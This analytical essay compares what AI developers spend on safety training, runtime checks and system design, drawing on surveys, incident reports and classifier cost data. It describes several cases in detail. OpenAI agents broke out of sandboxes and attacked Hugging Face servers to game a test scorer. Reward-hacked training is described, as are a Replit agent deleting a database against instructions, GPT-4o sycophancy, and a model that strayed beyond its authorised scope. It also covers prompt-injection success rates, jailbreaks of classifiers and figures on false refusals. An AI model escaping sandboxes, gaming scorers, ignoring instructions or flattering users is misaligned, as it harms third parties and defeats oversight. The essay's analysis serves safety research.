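The essay also cites a survey of 2,527 decision-makers by Sinch, which sells customer communication software. Among organisations using AI agents to communicate with customers, 74 percent had been forced to shut one down or roll it back, rising to 81 percent among those with the most mature governance. The essay's explanation is that better-governed organisations notice more failures, which is plausible. They may also run more agents, which creates more chances for failure, or have improved their governance after a failure. Shutting down an agent is itself a system-design safeguard, so the 74 percent figure is evidence both that many agents went wrong and that their owners could stop them.

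Companies that sell safeguards have an obvious reason to prefer the more alarming reading of a survey. AvePoint, which sells software for governing company data, concludes in *The State of AI 2026* (2026) that the limit on companies' adoption of AI is their ability to "govern, observe, and control" it. That may well be right, and a company that works with many customers can know things that academics don't. But answers about specific controls, such as whether an agent can write to a live database, deserve more weight than a seller's judgement that customers aren't ready.

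### The missing budget question

Pan and colleagues' questionnaire has no question about safety spending, and neither of McKinsey's 2026 reports gives a budget split by layer. A question that could measure the split would have to list activities, because a team that made its agent read-only for the sake of reliability may not think of this as safety work. Pan and colleagues asked each respondent to choose one system and answer every question about it, which would help here too. The question might read:

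*Choose one AI system that real users rely on. Over the past 12 months, roughly how many days did your staff spend on each of the following, and how much did you pay outside suppliers for it?*

1. *Changing a model's weights to make it behave more safely.*
2. *Building or running automatic checks that can block an input, output or action.*
3. *Recording or reviewing the system's behaviour without being able to block it.*
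4. *Limiting what the system can reach or do, including permissions, sandboxes, step limits, approval steps and shutdown.*
5. *Testing for harmful behaviour, mostly before release.*
6. *Writing safety prompts, policies and legal reviews.*

*For each item, how much of this work would you have done anyway for other reasons, such as reliability?*

The first, second and fourth items cover the three layers. The third and fifth count monitoring and evaluation separately, and the sixth does the same for prompts and paperwork so that they don't inflate any layer. The final part gives a range for each layer, from the work a team did only for safety to all the work that contributed to safety. The question leaves out the share of a developer's model fee that pays for safety training, because the deployer can't see how much it is.

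The survey would also need a rule for counting the time people spend approving actions. Suppose an engineer builds an approval step in two days, and staff then review 200 requests a day at one minute each. Over 220 working days, the reviews take about 733 hours, or 92 eight-hour days. The team's effort on system design is either 2 days or 94, depending on whether the reviews count. Reporting both figures would be best, because the first measures the time needed to add the safeguard and the second adds the time needed to keep it running.

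Two people at each company would probably have to answer, one who knows the budget and one who knows the permissions. A national statistics office could survey a random sample of companies, which would avoid both the sponsor's interest and the bias of recruiting respondents at a summit on agents. It should also ask which controls are switched on today, since the number of days spent on a control doesn't show whether it works.

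## What incident reports say failed, and what was funded afterwards

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI's investigation found failures in training, runtime enforcement and system design, and the company then put more work into all three. Incident reports provide some of the information missing from budgets and surveys, because a company explaining a failure usually names the safeguard that failed and describes what it is building in response. But companies mostly write these reports about failures that got past every safeguard, which makes the last safeguard look like the weakest.

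### The Hugging Face breach

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string. From 7 July OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' records for METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service, and that about 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

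Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for a way to cheat the test's automatic scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to fool, so an answer they had found days earlier would have passed.

OpenAI reports in its technical account that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

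### The models' safety training

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was a public product that had been through safety training, but OpenAI tested it with some other safeguards turned off.

Much less is known about the internal model. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not plan to release it. Wijk and colleagues understood that it was neither a "helpful-only" model nor one that researchers had deliberately built to misbehave, but OpenAI redacted some details of its training and use. OpenAI also wrote that research workloads often lack production safeguards, "such as safety classifiers and model training", without specifying what this model lacked.

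This gap makes it hard to judge how far training failed. If the internal model had received OpenAI's full safety training, the breach is strong evidence that such training isn't enough for a persistent agent under pressure. If it had received less, part of the cause may be that OpenAI didn't apply methods it already had.

The published numbers are not enough to compare how likely agents on the two models were to use the main message board. A search for agents that had used it returned 1,074 records from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the investigators' report doesn't give the number of agents launched on each. If OpenAI launched about nine times as many agents on the internal model, agents on the two models were about equally likely to use the board.

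The agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but didn't reliably refrain from joining it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes reasoning in which agents called the attack unethical and declined to join, but these were a small minority. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent quickly took part. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then carried on. One paused over the risk of harming a real company, but continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

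### Missing safeguards and missed alerts

OpenAI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether leaving them on would have prevented the attack, but thought it would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

Other protections were missing with less justification. The tests ran without the longer system prompts that OpenAI's customers get, and without "auto-review", an option that has a second model check risky actions before they run. They also lacked the monitors that read a model's reasoning, although these covered many of OpenAI's large training runs and, by its account, "a significant majority" of internal coding-agent use. A monitor that only reads the reasoning would have interfered with the measurement much less than a filter that blocks hacking.

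OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and with controls on outgoing traffic. But the agents needed software packages, so OpenAI connected their environments to a shared internal service that could fetch packages from outside. That service had previously unknown flaws, and the agents used it to communicate with each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

OpenAI also had ordinary security monitoring, which raised the alarm several times before the breach:

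- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The leaders handling the incident did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

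OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed a shared credential and resumed the tests on 7 July. Shortly after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by a different route. The repair had changed the environment but not the model, and it lasted about a day at most. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The May and June signs are also evidence that detection alone is not enough, since both times someone noticed the behaviour and the work continued.

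### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. The company had AI monitors reread millions of past runs and traced the behaviour to training. In one run that contributed to the internal model, agents increasingly probed parts of the system that they had no legitimate reason to access. Some of this probing earned a reward, which made it more likely to happen again. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy the original, and the scoring system gave it full credit.

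The unauthorised communication also seems to have started in training. OpenAI had taught its models to work together through an official tool, and thinks they generalised this to situations where the tool was switched off. The overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat during the run, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data with each other, rose sharply.

A fault in the evaluation made matters worse. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. A better test would have left out the impossible tasks or rewarded agents for reporting them.

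OpenAI then tested whether its production safeguards would have helped. Running an agent with the software and system prompt that customers get could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried it on. The new reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

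These results support the view that OpenAI's main mistake was to leave existing protections out of its research environment. They are weaker than they look as evidence about particular layers. The hundredfold drop doesn't separate the effect of a prompt from that of the surrounding software. OpenAI calls some of the experiments preliminary, and it ran all of them after learning exactly what the agents had done. An alert a day earlier would have helped only if someone had stopped the run.

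No outsider has checked OpenAI's explanation in full. OpenAI agreed seven questions with METR and Redwood, including one, added at OpenAI's request, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The review did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked or whether the remedies were adequate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI also restricted the review to a short period in July. The formal window began on 26 June, but nearly all the records that Wijk and colleagues read dated from 7 July or later, after most of the missed warnings. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outsiders in future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's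 remedies address the cause.

### What OpenAI paid for afterwards

The first response was to stop things. OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, ended the ExploitGym tests, and stopped all training and use of the internal model. Its two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed, and the largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. The longer-term work reached every layer:

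- **System design.** OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for code that a model writes, with two separate sets of network controls around high-risk work. It removed the shared package service from the research environment and reduced standing privileges.
- **Monitoring and runtime enforcement.** OpenAI extended its reasoning monitors, with their 20 percent overhead, to training and tests where they hadn't run before. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, and otherwise should pause the work.
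- **Training.** New graders assess how an agent completed a task, as well as whether it did, and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. OpenAI is also building exercises that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents and to stay within their permissions when they come across an exposed credential.

OpenAI also wrote clearer rules on who must respond to an incident and who can stop a run. Given what happened to the alerts in May and June, this may have been the cheapest useful change, though it isn't a fourth layer.

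It's difficult to tell which layer got the most money. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" to meeting the company's new security standards for research environments. The monitor is the only remedy with a published overhead, and the training work has no published cost. OpenAI also says that many of its alignment methods were in development well before July, so some of the spending on them would have happened anyway. The incident probably changed spending on isolation and monitoring more than on training, though this is a guess from the descriptions.

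Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) gives one dollar figure, outside experts' estimate that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the hack. The estimate does not include the cost of any remedies.

OpenAI attributes the pause and the new safeguards to both the breach and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be able to carry out critical cyberattacks. Some of the new spending was therefore meant to prevent a danger that hadn't yet caused an incident.

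### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Describing the tests as misconfigured attributes the breaches to system design.

The remedies were somewhat broader. Anthropic explained in its August follow-up that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. It also built its classifier for escape attempts, which is runtime enforcement. The transfer of 150 engineers came earlier, so it was not a remedy.

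Training may have mattered less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Even a well-trained agent told to attack a practice target might damage a real one by mistake if the environment doesn't separate them. At OpenAI, many agents had written down that Hugging Face was out of bounds. A fair comparison would need the same kind of evidence about how Anthropic's models identified their targets.

### Replit's deleted database

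Replit sells a coding agent built on other companies' models. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it, although he had told it to make no further changes. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and announced two system design measures. Replit would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones, and it was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making them.

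A better-trained model might have obeyed Lemkin's instruction, but Replit couldn't retrain another company's model. Separating the databases protected its customers whichever model it used. The remedy didn't spread to the rest of the industry. PocketOS lost its live database nine months later, again because nothing separated an agent's routine work from live data.

### GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra

In two other cases OpenAI traced the problem to the model itself. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In its May account, OpenAI blamed training changes that had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward that had limited flattery. One of the changes was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable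 answers.

Testing also fell short. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and user trials looked good, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It promised to build such tests, let behavioural problems block a launch, and change its training methods. OpenAI also restored the old model, a system-design measure that stopped the harm while it worked on the cause.

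OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The tests caught a problem that training had failed to prevent. Tighter permissions might have made the model safe enough for some uses, but OpenAI decided not to rely on them for a public release. Reuters' account doesn't establish where OpenAI directed its effort next.

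| Case | How it came to light | Layer the company blamed | Where the remedy went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach (OpenAI, 2026) | Security alert, after the damage | Training, runtime enforcement and system design | All three, plus incident response |
| Breaches during tests (Anthropic, 2026) | Company disclosure, after the damage | System design | Runtime enforcement, paused tests and training |
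| Database deletion (Replit, 2025) | Customer's complaint | System design | System design |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2025) | Behaviour noticed after release | Training, and gaps in evaluation | Rollback, then training and evaluation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Tests before release | Training | Release withheld |

Among five well-known cases, whenever agents damaged or entered someone's systems, the company improved system design, runtime checks or both. The two cases that a company blamed mainly on training involved either a chatbot's words or a model that the company hadn't released. Five cases are far too few to calculate a meaningful ratio, and four of them come from two developers.

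### Why the outer barrier gets the blame

Much of this pattern may come from how incidents become public. If a check blocks an agent's bad decision or a sandbox contains it, usually nobody outside the company is harmed. The public hears about the decision when the last barrier fails, and that barrier is nearly always part of runtime enforcement or system design.

Suppose agents carry out a million tasks and try something dangerous in 1,000 of them. A runtime check stops 900 of these attempts and a sandbox contains 95 of the remaining 100, so five become incidents in the outside world. Investigators will correctly find that the check and the sandbox failed in all five. But training also failed in those five, and in the 995 other cases that never led to a post-mortem. Halving the number of dangerous attempts would halve the expected number of incidents, and so would halving either the share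 of attempts the check misses or the share of those the sandbox fails to contain.

The leak still tends to get most of the attention because it is a specific flaw, a particular team is responsible for it, and engineers can often fix it within days. Nobody can point to one line of code that made a model too persistent, and changing the model may take months. Deployers also look only at the outer layers because they have no access to the training records.

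OpenAI's own timeline contains an example. On 8 May, an agent in a training run tried to break through the shared package service to reach the internet and failed. Isolation worked that day, so OpenAI had no incident to explain to the public. In late August, after agents had succeeded and Hugging Face had been attacked, OpenAI published its finding that training had encouraged this sort of behaviour.

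The simple example also assumes that the barriers fail independently, which is unlikely when agents are persistent. If each serious attempt to escape a sandbox has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 attempts have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one escape. Training that halves the number of attempts lowers that chance only to 78 percent, while training that cuts them to 30 lowers it to 3 percent. In that situation, training appears to help much only if it reduces attempts drastically. The chance of an escape is higher still if agents share what they learn, or if a model has already practised similar escapes in training.

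Ng and colleagues' finding that working controls would have prevented most of their 52 incidents has the same limitation. Incidents are by definition cases that existing controls didn't stop, so the sample can't show whether better training would have prevented them for less money.

The bias isn't overwhelming, since OpenAI did blame training for the Hugging Face breach, which it could do because it had the agents' written reasoning and the records of the model's training runs. The bias can also be toward blaming training. A sycophantic answer does its harm as soon as someone reads it, so if no filter checks for flattery, there is no outer barrier to blame and training has plainly failed.

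Companies could correct for some of this by reporting blocked and contained attempts alongside incidents. Anthropic has published one such figure, the block rate for its internal agents. Incident reports alone can't show whether training is reducing the number of dangerous attempts, but such figures for successive models, measured with the same monitor on similar work, would help.

### Robinson's criticism and OpenAI's position

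David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left in 2026 after more than three years and published an essay in The Atlantic about the company's safety culture. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that OpenAI fixes problems only when they emerge, and that this effectively guarantees failures. He cites the Hugging Face breach and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop a rogue agent. He wants AI companies to learn from fields like nuclear engineering and aviation, which build in redundancy so that no single failure leads to disaster.

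OpenAI's conduct before the breach gives Robinson considerable support. The company repaired the package service in early July and restarted the tests, but it required reasoning monitors on such tests only after the agents had broken into another company. In its technical report, OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective, which is close to what Robinson asks for. His criticism of the tests themselves is less fair, since OpenAI ran them to find dangerous abilities before releasing a model. OpenAI also slowed down partly because of what Astra might be able to do, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for a public incident.

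OpenAI would accept part of the description and defend it. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI develops continuously, so learning from the current system is the way to make the next one safe. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, studying how people use and misuse them, and giving society time to adapt. In July 2026 it added that tests before release will never perfectly match real use, so it wants to pair them with limited, monitored deployment and the ability to pause or roll back. The GPT-4o update is a decent example of the method working, because the tests missed the problem, real use exposed it, and OpenAI could restore the old model.

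The method depends on early failures being small enough to recover from. MIRI, a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, makes this objection in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*. It argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, a developer should wait until it knows how to avoid it. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, made a narrower criticism. According to Fortune's *OpenAI ex-policy lead Brundage accuses the company of rewriting its AI safety history* (2025), he thought the company's position inclined OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

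The model that did most of the damage in the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release. A cautious rollout to customers couldn't have caught the problem, because the harm happened in the laboratory. Protection at that stage has to come from training, runtime checks and isolation inside the company, including for models that no customer will use.

OpenAI seems to have accepted this. It says it has moved safety work deeper into a model's life cycle and will slow or stop development when it can't adequately safeguard a system. It now wants stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and is setting thresholds for intervening when a model misbehaves during a run. Before restarting its largest planned run, it used smaller runs to check the models' behaviour and the safeguards.

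This includes some of what a safety case needs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and notes their long use in safety-critical industries. A safety case written before training would argue that the run itself is acceptably safe. It would have to explain, for instance, why the sandbox should hold if the model turns out to be more capable than expected, and who will stop the run if the sandbox fails. OpenAI's August posts describe evidence that could support such an argument, but they don't commit the company to publishing one or to getting an outsider's approval before a run begins.

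Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argues in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing means giving laboratories enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and doesn't require a delay of fixed length. By that measure, the length of the two-week pause matters less than what OpenAI had to demonstrate before resuming. A published safety case would let outsiders judge whether OpenAI had allowed enough time.

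## What training, runtime checks and system design cost and achieve

A developer pays for safety training mostly once per model, but pays for a runtime check every time someone uses the model. A design limit takes engineering time to build and can then prevent useful work. Training and runtime checks both use compute, so their costs are the easiest to compare.

Let *F* be the compute a developer spends on safety training for one model, *I* the compute it uses to serve that model over its lifetime, and *r* the overhead of a runtime check. The check costs *rI* over the model's lifetime, so the two costs are equal when

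*F* = *rI*, or *I* = *F*/*r*.

If a runtime check adds 23.7 percent to the compute used to serve a model, it will have used as much compute as the safety training once serving has used 4.2 times as much as that training. If it adds 1 percent, the two are equal at 100 times. If customers use the model more than that, the check uses more compute than the training.

For example, suppose safety training takes 2 percent as much compute as pretraining (an invented figure). At the higher overhead, the check has used more compute than safety training once serving has used about 8 percent as much as pretraining. At the lower overhead, that happens only once serving has used twice as much as pretraining.

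The formula omits the cost of training the classifier, and *F* includes chips but not the people who write and grade training examples. The developer also pays *F* again for each new model. Anthropic released the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 on 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026, about two months apart. If customers switch to each new model quickly, each round of safety training covers less use, which makes training relatively more expensive. A classifier that reads only text can carry over to the next model.

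For most deployers, *F* is included in the fee for the model and they can't change it, so they only have to decide whether a check prevents enough harm to justify its overhead.

### The falling cost of a classifier

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a well-documented runtime check whose overhead has fallen. They screen for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trained them on artificial conversations, which it generated from a written "constitution" of rules about what is allowed.

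The first version had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7 percent to inference compute and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86 to 4.4 percent, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

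*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic then made the system use less compute and harder to bypass. Anthropic first replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single one that reads the response along with the conversation before it. This caught more attacks but used 50 percent more compute than the original system.

They then added a classifier in front of the main one. It reads all the traffic, uses about a third as much compute as the main classifier, and passes on roughly 10 percent of the traffic to it. If the main classifier uses 1 unit of compute per conversation, the pair uses about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. Much of the saving at this stage came from ordinary engineering and newer models, which by themselves cut the main classifier's compute use by two thirds.

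In the final version, a linear probe replaced the lightweight classifier. The probe takes numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes, multiplies them by learned weights and adds them up to score how harmful the exchange looks. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters would need about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. In production, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the main classifier, and the system used a weighted average of their two scores to decide whether to block.

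| System | Compute, relative to the first design | Serious flaws found in testing | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then main classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and main classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

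If the first design added 23.7 percent, the final one should add 3.5 percent of that, or about 0.8 percent. This fits Anthropic's estimate of roughly 1 percent for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

The fall in overhead is large enough to change how the cost of runtime checks compares with that of a developer's other safety work. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's accounts, serving paying customers took no more than 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. At that share, at most $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion of the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. A check that added 23.7 percent to all of that spending would cost about $570 million to $810 million, compared with $24 million to $34 million for one that added 1 percent.

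If everything else was R&D, and safety took 6 percent of that as it did in Anthropic's sample week, safety R&D cost about $330 million to $390 million over the same six months. The old classifiers would then have cost about 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as all safety R&D, and the new ones would cost 6 to 10 percent as much. These numbers are rough, partly because some of the spending that doesn't go to serving paying customers isn't R&D either, but such errors are unlikely to cancel out a fall in overhead of more than 95 percent.

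Compute is no longer much of an argument against runtime checks when a classifier guards a large model against a few kinds of dangerous content. It still matters in other cases. The main classifier is a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, and it would add closer to 10 percent to the cost of running a model a tenth as expensive to run as Opus 4. Checks that reason about an agent's actions also add more overhead, as OpenAI's 20 percent figure for monitoring its riskiest work suggests.

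### How good the cheaper classifier is

The new system is clearly cheaper, but the evidence that it is also more robust is weaker than the table suggests. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious flaw if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found only one in 198,000 attempts. If flaws were as easy to find as in the first design, they would have expected about 3.7, with around a 12 percent chance of finding one or none. The attackers' questions and rewards also differed between rounds.

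No tester found a single strategy that got the final system to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Using substantial effort and automated tools, expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks against the previous version. These jailbreaks work across most questions on a subject. Getting past the classifiers can also make the model less useful to the attacker. In one test, two attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 and 49 percent. An attacker who gets an answer is therefore more likely to get a wrong one, though Cunningham and colleagues expect that people could develop attacks that damage the model's abilities less.

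The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original 0.38 percent. But when Cunningham and colleagues measured the first design on production traffic, its refusal rate was only 0.073 percent, so the like-for-like drop is about a third. The final version also refused slightly more than the two versions before it. Still, it refused only one in 2,000 exchanges, and some of those refusals were presumably correct.

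Some users can be affected much more than the average user. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a biologist might run into the system regularly even though most users never notice it.

The comparison covers compute, robustness and refusals but not delay. The design should keep delay low, since the probe runs while the model is writing and about 94 percent of traffic never reaches the main classifier. But for an agent that takes hundreds of actions, a one-second wait before each one would add several minutes. A fair comparison with training would have to include this delay, because trained behavior adds no separate wait.

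### The same model with and without safeguards

The best way to measure what a runtime layer adds is to attack the same model with and without it. Developers have published several such tests for prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email or a web page. The result without the layer reflects the trained model and any system prompt, and the difference between the two results comes from the added safeguards.

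Anthropic did this for browser agents with an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The technology news site VentureBeat reports a later test on Opus 4.8, as well as results for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. The last column below is the attack success rate with safeguards divided by the rate without them, which approximates the share of otherwise successful attacks that the safeguards missed.

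| Test | Attacks that succeeded, safeguards off | Safeguards on | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5, browser | 12.0% | 2.4% | 20% |
| Sonnet 4.5, browser | 13.8% | 1.9% | 14% |
| Opus 4.5, browser | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% | 73% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 2% |

These results are comparable only within a row. Without safeguards, Opus 4.8 did far worse than Opus 4.5, probably because its test was harder. In Anthropic's other results, newer models resist injection better.

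Runtime safeguards vary widely in how much protection they add. In the browser, they stopped nearly all the attacks that got past Opus 4.8. But when Opus 4.6 used a graphical interface, a persistent attacker still succeeded more than half the time with safeguards in place. In a constrained coding environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards, so they could not have improved the result.

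The quality of runtime checks matters as much as having them. In Anthropic's browser test with Opus 4.5, an older set of safeguards lowered the attack success rate only from 8.0 to 7.6 percent, while the improved set lowered it to 1.4 percent. A survey that asked companies whether they had runtime checks against prompt injection would get the same answer for both sets.

Better checks also narrowed the gap in attack success between models. Without checks, attacks succeeded 5.8 percentage points more often on Sonnet 4.5 than on Opus 4.5. With the improved checks, the gap was half a point. So a deployer that can't afford the best-trained model may be able to make up much of the difference with a good check.

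Training can also make a large difference by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports results on a benchmark of 1,130 injection attacks in 28 scenarios, with Anthropic's added safeguards off. An attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. The improvement comes from the model, but Anthropic doesn't separate the effect of safety training from that of greater general capability.

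GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 20.0 percent on the same benchmark. This comparison is less useful for separating the effects of each layer, because Anthropic tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include runtime checks.

A runtime check prevents fewer successful attacks when the model is better trained. A check that stops 90 percent of the attacks that get past the model prevents 27 successful attacks per 100 attempts if the model lets through 30, but fewer than two if the model lets through two. The check may still be worthwhile if one successful attack can empty an account.

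With Opus 5, attacks on the browser agent in Anthropic's own software succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The true success rate in similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2 percent, and attackers outside the company may try things that its tests don't include. A few weeks later, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had tricked Claude Code into running an attacker's code up to 80 percent of the time. Anthropic said the behaviour was working as designed. The two results concern different products, but the second is a good reason not to treat a zero in a developer's own test as a guarantee.

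### False refusals from training

Training also causes false refusals, and developers have made progress here too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 wrongly refused 0.82 percent of harmless test requests, down from 3.05 percent for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 gave a harmless response to 99.71 percent of harmful requests. Anthropic ran this test with a near-final version of its system prompt but without its live probes and monitoring.

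Haiku's false refusal rate and the classifiers' 0.05 percent were measured on different kinds of requests, so the 16-fold difference between them doesn't show that training causes 16 times as many false refusals. The tests of Haiku used harmless questions about sensitive subjects, where mistakes are most likely. The classifiers' rate covers all production traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons. To compare the layers, a developer would have to run both on the same harmless requests.

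The Opus 5 card's tests of coding agents show the trade-off between safety and usefulness more clearly, because they use the same requests for each model. Sonnet 5 refused 92.4 percent of malicious requests and completed 91.6 percent of permitted security tasks. Opus 5 refused slightly fewer malicious requests, 89.0 percent, but completed 99.8 percent of permitted tasks. Sonnet 5's extra caution stopped about 3 more malicious requests per 100 but also led to about 8 more failures per 100 permitted tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that this next Opus model helped with permitted security tasks more often than any other model Anthropic tested, and refused malicious requests least often.

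A developer can change this balance at runtime without retraining. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains that the company chose a wider safety margin for its cyber classifiers because the model was better at hacking, accepting that they would block some harmless uses. Anthropic did the same for Opus 5.5, but called the wider margin temporary while it reduced false positives. Compute figures don't include the burden on security researchers whose legitimate work gets blocked.

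### What training does inside a weak sandbox

In November 2026 Anthropic published Siren, a test that ran six models in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened in the same ways. The models did routine maintenance, and some tasks couldn't be finished without leaving the sandbox. The four newest models misused credentials or files they found outside it in 0.6 to 1.6 percent of scenarios, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7 percent and Mythos 5 in 25.8 percent. None of the models had the protections that surround Anthropic's products, so the difference came from the models themselves.

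Anthropic's researchers had trouble explaining the drop. In one of the new models, Mythos 5.2, use of the outside resources declined during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training contributed. But the newer models also raised the possibility that they were being tested in 43 to 67 percent of scenarios, compared with 29 to 36 percent for the two older ones, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this suspicion or training had caused the drop.

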